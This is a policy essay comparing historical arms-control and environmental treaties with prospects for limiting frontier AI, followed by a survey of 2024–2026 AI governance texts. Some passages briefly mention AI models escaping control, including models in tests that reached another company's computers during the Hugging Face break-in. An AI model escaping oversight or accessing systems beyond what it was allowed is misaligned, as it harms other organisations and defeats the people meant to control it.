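During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, fixed that delay. It was easy to agree on because it limited neither side's weapons.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1958, four years after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The talks stalled over underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government would accept no more than three. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered an alternative draft that excluded underground tests. The following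 July, the three governments settled the final text in ten days.

The Cuban missile crisis was only one of the causes of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Parents were also worried about radioactive strontium in milk, the United States and the Soviet Union had just finished large series of nuclear tests, and Khrushchev had fallen out with China.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has no inspectors. It bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries can detect from a distance. France and China refused to sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each exploded more weapons after the treaty than before it. The treaty therefore greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. An AI treaty that banned only training runs that were easy to detect might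 have a similar result.

#### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. The Early Notification Convention obliges a state to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, and the Assistance Convention organises emergency help. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both on the first day they were open for signature.

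They could move this fast because the IAEA had already produced voluntary guidelines on both subjects after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, publishing them in 1984 and 1985. Government experts turned these guidelines into treaty language in about four weeks.

The conventions also require very little. They don't provide for inspectors or make reactors safer, though fallout tends to expose a government that stays silent. A convention on reactor safety opened for signature only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Governments could probably agree just as quickly to notify each other of AI incidents. But an escaped AI agent leaves no fallout for a country like Sweden to detect, so a government would find it easier to say nothing.

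#### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985 that committed them to little more than research. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a full phase-out. According to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, the world has now eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

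It is unclear how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators set it aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. Business interests mattered too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and was working on substitutes. The hole probably contributed more to the stricter limits of 1990, by which time scientists had shown that CFCs caused it.

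The Montreal Protocol would enter into force only when at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. This meant that the first countries to join would not face limits alone. China and India joined in the early 1990s, after richer countries had agreed to help pay for their switch to substitutes.

Governments report their own production of CFCs, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. There is no comparable check for AI, because training a model leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

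### Iraq and stronger inspections

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had visited its declared sites regularly without finding anything wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council let inspectors go almost anywhere, and within months they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. At one site, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

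The IAEA's members took about six years to respond in full. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. North Korea refused one the next year. The agency then began a reform programme, which it named 93+2 because it expected to finish within two years of 1993. By 1995 it had introduced the changes its existing powers allowed, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites. Wider access needed each state's consent, and the Board didn't approve the model agreement for it, the Additional Protocol, until 1997. More than 140 countries have since brought one into force. Iran signed one in 2003 but has never ratified it.

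An AI agency would probably also begin by inspecting declared sites, since governments accept that more easily. The discovery of a secret data centre might then lead governments to grant it wider access, as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme did for the IAEA. But inspectors found that programme only because Iraq had lost a war, and nobody should count on a country with frontier AI losing one.

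### A ban without inspectors

No single disaster led to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from any on chemical weapons. A year later President Nixon renounced biological weapons, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country that had nuclear weapons. The superpowers then agreed on a ban without an inspection agency.

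The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a violation but couldn't prove it, and a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible for the outbreak.

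Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters while exposing biotechnology companies' secrets. AI companies could make the same argument against inspections under an AI treaty.

The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted better than its enforcement. It bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, whatever technique is used to make them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally read international law as technology-neutral, so the convention covers synthetic biology without mentioning it. A ban on superintelligence defined by purpose would last longer than a FLOP ceiling for the same reason, but compliance would be as hard to inspect as it is under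 the convention.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 killed millions of people, but nearly seven years later the treaty governments wrote in response is still not open for signature. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after "an arduous three-year negotiating process" (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025, in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*). The United States withdrew from the talks in January 2025 and left the WHO a year later.

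Governments postponed the hardest question in the Pandemic Agreement, how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them, to an annex. Countries must finish this annex before they can sign or ratify the agreement (WHO, 2026). They missed the original deadline of May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), from November, gives a new target of May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

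The dispute is about what countries get in return for sharing pathogen samples and data. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African governments want countries or regions to keep the samples and data. To get them, manufacturers would have to accept conditions of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Pakistan, speaking for its region, responded to the view that manufacturers can get genetic sequences anyway by saying that this isn't the same as lawful and traceable access. Indonesia said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

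An AI treaty would probably run into the same dispute. Under it, most countries would accept inspections and give up large-scale training in exchange for a share of benefits that others control. If the drafters left that share to an annex, those countries might wait years for it.

Amending an existing treaty was faster. Governments agreed on changes to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in most countries in September 2025. Governments have no comparable treaty on frontier AI to amend.

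### Shocks that led to no treaty

Most of these cases are well known because an agreement followed, and that makes them a poor sample. Someone who studies only successful treaties will find a shock before many of them and may conclude that shocks produce treaties. To test that, one also has to count the shocks after which governments did little:

| Shock | What some people wanted | What happened |
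| --- | --- | --- |
| Second World War | An international air force to stop aggression | The UN Charter asked members to keep national air units ready, and they never agreed on terms for supplying them |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Rules on notification and emergency help | Voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, autumn 2001 | Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention | The United States kept up its opposition and the talks ended |
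| Fukushima, March 2011 | Stricter binding rules on reactor safety | A non-binding declaration in February 2015 |
| NotPetya cyberattack, June 2017 | Limits on cyberattacks by states | No treaty that limits them |

The air force had respectable support. American international lawyers discussed its merits in detail in 1944, but enthusiasm had faded within months, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). NotPetya is the closest of these cases to AI. It began as an attack on Ukraine, spread through companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. A UN group of experts on rules for cyberspace had broken up without agreement that month, and the attack didn't revive a push for a binding treaty.

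Three of the eleven shocks in the two tables led to a binding agreement within three years: the Cuban Missile Crisis, the ozone hole and Chernobyl. These cases are also hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often shocks lead to agreements, but they do show that a frightening event is often not enough to produce one.

The same agency dealt with the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Three Mile Island released little radiation and remained an American problem, but it led to guidelines that were ready when Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe. A minor AI incident might similarly matter more than it seems at the time if it leads experts to write something that governments can use after a worse one.

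The attacks of 11 September 2001 also support the case for having a text ready. Within 17 days the Security Council ordered every UN member to act against the financing of terrorism. On the day of the attacks, a 1999 convention on that subject had four of the 22 ratifications it needed, and it was in force by the following April. But governments have been negotiating a comprehensive convention against terrorism since 2000 and still can't agree on its scope. The Security Council could also move quickly on AI, though the United States or China could veto any order.

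### When the shock is a rival's success

In all three quick cases, governments feared something that could hurt both sides. When a rival has shown that it can build something new, governments have usually responded by competing. Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme after Hiroshima. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and four months later he ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and within a year the United States had created NASA and was spending more on missiles and science education. The two countries did not sign a treaty on outer space until 1967.

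A third country's progress on a weapon has sometimes led rivals to cooperate. China's first nuclear test in October 1964 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a stronger shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature less than four years later. After India's test in 1974, the two joined other exporters in forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear sales.

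If AI follows this pattern, a capability jump by an American company would make China race harder, and a Chinese jump would do the same to the United States. A jump that put dangerous AI within reach of many smaller countries might push the two towards an agreement, probably one that restricted everyone else more than themselves. This prediction rests on only five events, so it deserves modest confidence. AI also differs in a way that could matter a lot, since a sufficiently alarming system could frighten the government that owns it, whereas nobody thought a hydrogen bomb might escape and act on its own.

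### Do treaties achieve their aims?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites many precedents for its articles. It notes in its commentary that a precedent shows governments can carry out a plan but doesn't show that the plan will be effective.

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work. According to Hoffman's article in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. They then combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones.

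| Field | Did treaties have their intended effects? |
| --- | --- |
| Trade and finance | Yes, consistently |
| Environment | No measurable effect overall |
| Human rights | No measurable effect overall, with some signs of harm |
| Humanitarian crises | No measurable effect overall |
| Maritime issues | No measurable effect overall |
| Security | No measurable effect overall |

Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weakened the text until everyone could accept it.

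These results are discouraging for an AI agency that can only inspect and report. They are more encouraging for treaties that deny chips or trade to nonmembers, and for starting with a small group of countries instead of the whole UN.

But the review is a limited guide to AI. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out American–Soviet arms control, the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. "Oversight" in a human rights treaty may mean a committee that reads reports rather than inspectors who count chips. Verified security treaties are also rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two major ones in other areas of arms control. The review's averages can also hide individual successes such as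 the Montreal Protocol, which belongs to a field where treaties had no measurable effect overall.

The review also found larger effects at signature than at ratification, and none when treaties took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change how governments behave. It is equally plausible that governments sign treaties that commit them to what they had already decided to do. If so, an AI treaty would mostly record a change of mind that had other causes.

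### How well the cases fit AI

| Case | What AI shares with it | What AI lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan and IAEA | A country in the lead, and a scarce physical input | A demonstration as plain as Hiroshima, and developers under state control |
| Test ban | Two main rivals | A forbidden act that other countries can detect from afar |
| Chernobyl | Accidents that cross borders | An established agency with guidelines ready |
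| Ozone | A few large producers | Good substitutes, and an independent check in the atmosphere |
| Iraq | Hidden sites that routine inspections could miss | A defeated state that has to admit inspectors |
| Biological weapons | Research with civilian uses, in buildings that look ordinary | Military leaders who see little use for it |
| Pandemic Agreement | A dispute over who shares the benefits | A disaster that has already reached every country |

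The most important difference may be the lack of a comparable disaster. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also lists basic limits on any such argument, including that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test what a different plan in 1946 would have done. The review still finds the comparison useful for showing what to avoid and for making ambitious proposals respectable. That seems right, since the Baruch Plan is better evidence of how an offer can fail than of what would succeed.

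Earlier treaties also offer no model for ending a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a single state can leave.

AI also advances faster than the technologies in these cases. The Montreal Protocol took 28 months from the report of the ozone hole to signature, and another 15 and a half to enter into force. If training efficiency triples each year, a FLOP ceiling set on the day of a shock would be about 13 times too high after 28 months, and about 54 times too high when the treaty took effect. If the protocol's members can't reach consensus, they can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without a new round of ratifications. An AI treaty could copy this rule, but the United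 States and China would probably each insist on a veto.

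## What governments have signed and refused since 2024

Since 2024 governments have signed two treaties about AI and a larger number of declarations. One treaty protects human rights, and the other founds an organisation in Shanghai. Neither limits the training of advanced models, and the declarations that deal with frontier AI are not legally binding.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius. The convention's full set of principles applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the same principles or by taking "other appropriate measures",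 and it can change its choice at any time.

Norway has chosen to apply the convention's principles to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the European Union will rely on its own AI Act, according to the declarations collected in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention's strength therefore depends on domestic laws that governments can weaken. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear wording could undermine the convention's aims, especially since private companies do so much of the development of AI.

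Two of the convention's three exemptions concern defence and security. It does not cover national defence at all, which the European Commission (2025) attributes to the Council of Europe's statute. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, because the activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, although no international inspector would check that they do.

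The third exemption covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and it matters most for frontier AI. Suppose a company in a member state trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. The training is research, so the convention doesn't apply. Testing comes under the convention only if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in arguably could, because the models reached another company's computers. When the company releases the model, its government must address the risks by whatever method it has chosen. The convention doesn't apply to the army's use of the model for defence.

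The convention requires each party to assess whether to prohibit or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides this for itself, and the provision does not address how capable a model may become.

The convention also does not create an agency. Its parties will hold a conference when necessary, where they can exchange information and make recommendations. The Council of Europe's existing staff will assist them. Each state must report on its own compliance within two years of joining and name a domestic body to oversee that compliance. The parties settle disputes by negotiation.

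In principle, states could build a stronger agreement on this convention. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the Montreal Protocol grew out of a similar framework convention. But every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. A country that is outside the Council of Europe and didn't help draft the convention can join only after it enters into force, and only if the existing parties agree unanimously, so any one of them could block an invitation to China. The Council of Europe also has no authority over defence, which makes it a poor place to negotiate limits on a technology that armies want.

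The convention is not yet in force. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. To take effect, it needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it counts only toward the five. Even if the remaining four ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

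### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution in 2025. The panel assesses evidence and governments discuss it at the dialogue, but neither can make rules.

The panel has 40 members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. In its first report, presented in July, the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. This is close to the buffer between experts and policymakers that Ho and colleagues recommended, but it means the UN has no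 body whose job is to propose limits.

All 193 UN member states could take part in the dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the dialogue's goals as safe and trustworthy AI, compatible rules across countries, and open innovation. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was getting help to build their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

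The distribution of computing power helps explain that ranking. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for the other 191 countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the Geneva talks are about the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. A government with almost no frontier AI has more to gain from access than from a limit on training, so a forum that gives every country an equal voice may not be a natural starting point for a halt agreement.

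The dialogue also meets rarely. Its second session is in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first, and its present mandate ends there. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, agents would be able to handle tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by the second session as they could at the first. Philippe Metzger, who heads an international standards organisation, says in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* that the world is more fragmented and that consensus has become much harder to reach.

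### China's organisation and America's partnerships

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but the proposal did not win formal approval that year (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brazil, Serbia and Cuba also signed, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026),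 bringing the total to at least 34.

WAICO is therefore more than a proposal, although states normally have to ratify an agreement of this kind before it binds them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It has the form of the permanent body in many treaty proposals, but a different stated purpose. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation, and President Xi Jinping has promised to use it to help align rules and technical standards.

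In his speech in Shanghai that week, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept", according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. He also urged countries to encourage open source. The last two positions would make a halt agreement harder to negotiate. The complaint about national security is most naturally read as an objection to American export controls on chips, and the draft treaties would make the denial of chips their main penalty. A government that wants developers to publish their models will also not readily accept an agency that restricts who may have them.

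The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare minerals. The declaration had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Pax Silica includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based, so it already brings together some of the countries whose help a chip-based treaty would need. But its members joined to secure their supplies, and nobody has asked them to restrict AI training.

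A government can join more than one of these groups. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, joined Pax Silica and endorsed the leaders' call in September. On 2 September the United States and China both supported a consensus statement by innovation ministers from the G20 group of large economies. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that the ministers agreed on policies that favour innovation and on workforce development.

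### The leaders' call and the Security Council

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September 2026, makes three demands:

1. **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
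3. **UN member states** should use the mechanisms they already have and consider founding an international body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once AI crosses a capability threshold.

The third demand is the closest that a group of national leaders has come to endorsing an agency for frontier AI. It covers standards, verification and a response to dangerous capabilities, the main functions in the oversight proposals, but its wording is much more cautious than this list suggests. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors to data centres, or only publishing methods that national institutes might use. The call doesn't specify which capabilities would count as dangerous or who would measure them.

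The first demand, for mandatory testing, also has a gap. It is addressed to companies, but testing is mandatory only if someone can penalise a company for skipping it. The leaders who signed could pass laws imposing such penalties in their own countries, but few of the companies that train frontier models are based there.

News reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because the call remains open for endorsement. On 21 September the Finnish president's official page listed 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. The list included signatories from Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No one from the United States, China, France, Britain, Japan or India was on it.

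Two days later the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. It is the only body that could impose binding rules on the whole world, if no permanent member vetoed them. According to Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026), AI was a major topic at the General Assembly that week, and leaders called for better government supervision of the industry.

The best-known experts and executives in this debate want different things from governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-wrote the 2023 proposal for an inspectorate like the IAEA. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that September that companies pace their development, which they could begin without a treaty. Bengio keeps the UN panel out of policy but later endorsed the Paris declaration on behalf of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. Governments would still have to decide whether they want foreign inspectors, a slowdown by companies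 or better evidence first.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought leaders and company executives together in Paris to sign a declaration on AI safety and security. Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as of the next day:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
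- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

Only five of the nine countries had been on the September list. Google, Meta and every Chinese developer were missing. Britain signed, although in February 2025 it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement of an earlier Paris summit. China did sign that statement.

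The published versions differ. The one on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists six governments and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. It also describes a consensus on the need for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version also include "verification" among these areas. The Canadian page may carry an earlier draft, and the difference has no legal effect. The omission is still notable because verification is the hardest part of any treaty.

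The declaration contains three sets of promises. First, the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Second, they commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Third, they will share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

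The developers make the most specific promise, which is to build mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than the Council of Europe's convention, which mostly exempts work on unreleased models. It also addresses Hausenloy and colleagues' complaint that oversight usually begins after training has finished. Developers would still control the mechanisms, though, and the declaration doesn't specify when to use them. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

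Other promises have large escape clauses. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in keeping with existing practices. A company can therefore refuse an outside test it considers inappropriate without breaking this promise. Developers also promise to comply with national standards, which requires little of them in a country that has no such standards.

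*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports criticism from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no penalties or deadlines for the promises it contains. The declaration may still be useful to negotiators because it calls for common tests and a shared definition of an incident. Governments need both before inspectors from different countries can agree that a model is dangerous.

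The Paris text is weaker on institutions than the September call. Its signatories praise the call but don't repeat the demand for an international institution. Instead, they see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring the United States and China into the discussion but would also give both a say over the wording.

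### What Washington accepts and rejects

The United States has opposed international control of AI since at least September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that it rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump continued this policy in blunter language a year later, when he attacked a "globalist scheme". In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

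The administration does accept some oversight, as long as it is domestic and voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by companies. (The name uses the administration's term for all AI.)

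In December the US government added deadlines to the accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The US government is the most vocal opponent of international rules, but it has obtained more concrete promises from American companies than the Paris declaration did. The accord's deadlines are firmer than anything in the declaration, and its members include Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris.

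The accord would do little to reassure China, because an auditor hired by an American company is not neutral. It could still help a later agreement, because companies that already keep records for auditors would find it easier to admit inspectors, and the standards due in January could show what the American government is willing to examine.

The EU has stronger powers over companies through its AI Act, which is binding law in 27 countries and applies to American companies that sell there. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI under the Act as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models, the same gap that weakens the Council of Europe's convention.

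### What Trump and Xi agreed aloud

The United States and China have announced some form of cooperation on AI three times in 2026. In May they said they would work together on guardrails, but few details had emerged a month later (The Next Web, 2026). After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue between the two governments and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

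The third announcement followed talks in Shenzhen in November. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi emphasized human control.

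Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the most specific claim, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The two countries had put a narrower version in writing in November 2024, when the White House published President Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

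An oral understanding has some value because leaders may keep their word to avoid embarrassment or retaliation, but officials can't implement it without a written text. Being "involved" in a military decision could mean choosing every target or approving a list of a thousand, and each government can pick the meaning that suits it.

"Human control" is a similarly flexible phrase. A government that calls for it could support a ban on superintelligence, because many experts doubt that anyone could control such a system, or could race to build one, if it believes that its own engineers will stay in charge. China's use of the phrase shows that it takes the danger seriously enough to mention it to Trump, but not that it would stop a training run or admit a foreign inspector.

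The incident channel is the most promising of these announcements because, like the Washington–Moscow hotline, it is cheap and limits neither side. In MIRI's six-stage path to a halt, the American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration before such a channel is set up, but the two countries have announced the channel first. For it to work, they would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report it. Each would also need some confidence that the other wouldn't exploit an admission of failure.

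### How the texts compare

The table grades each text by what it would require governments or companies to do today. "In" means a government has signed or supported the text, but may not have ratified it.

| Text | Binding? | Covers frontier development? | Verification? | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Yes, once in force | Mostly not; it exempts research on unreleased systems | Each state oversees itself and reports | In, not ratified | Out |
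| UN panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | No | As a subject of study and discussion | No | Took part; voted against the panel's members | Took part |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | No | No; it covers supply chains | No | In | Out |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Yes, for states that complete the process of joining | No known limits | Not among its stated aims | Out | In |
| G20 innovation ministers' statement, September 2026 | No | No known limits | No | In | In |
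| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | No | Yes; it asks for testing before release | Asks states to explore an institution that could enable it | Out | Out |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No published text | Incidents only | No | In | In |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Yes, through companies' internal controls | Auditors whom the companies hire | In | Out |
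| Paris declaration, November 2026 | No | Yes, including training and internal use | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Out, though American companies signed | Out |
| Shenzhen understandings, November 2026 | No; oral | No | No | In | In |

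## How governments reacted to visible jumps in AI capability and to incidents

Many of these texts appeared within months of a startling AI event. The events may have prompted governments to act, or the timing may be a coincidence, since both startling events and government declarations have become common. Five cases since late 2022 allow a rough test: ChatGPT and GPT-4, DeepSeek's R1, Claude Mythos Preview, the break-in at Hugging Face, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

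The test is how far governments moved towards restraint in the six months after each event, on this scale:

1. A statement of concern
2. A voluntary commitment
3. A national rule
4. An arrangement between the United States and China
5. A binding treaty that limits or supervises frontier AI

The scale ranks steps by their form, so a weaker step can rank above a stronger one. For example, an oral promise between two presidents ranks above a national order that takes a model off the market, even though the order changes more. Steps against a rival, such as chip controls, don't count as restraint and need to be counted separately.

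### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had perhaps 100 million users two months later. GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

Governments reached the third step within six months of GPT-4's release. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks, partly because user data had leaked. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test new models before releasing them. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the text listed GPT-4 as one of the available models, which is good evidence that GPT-4 shaped the commitment. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August. They covered services offered to the public in China and exempted systems that companies had not released.

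The best-known response was the Bletchley summit, held in England in November 2023, seven and a half months after GPT-4's release. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Two days before the summit, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

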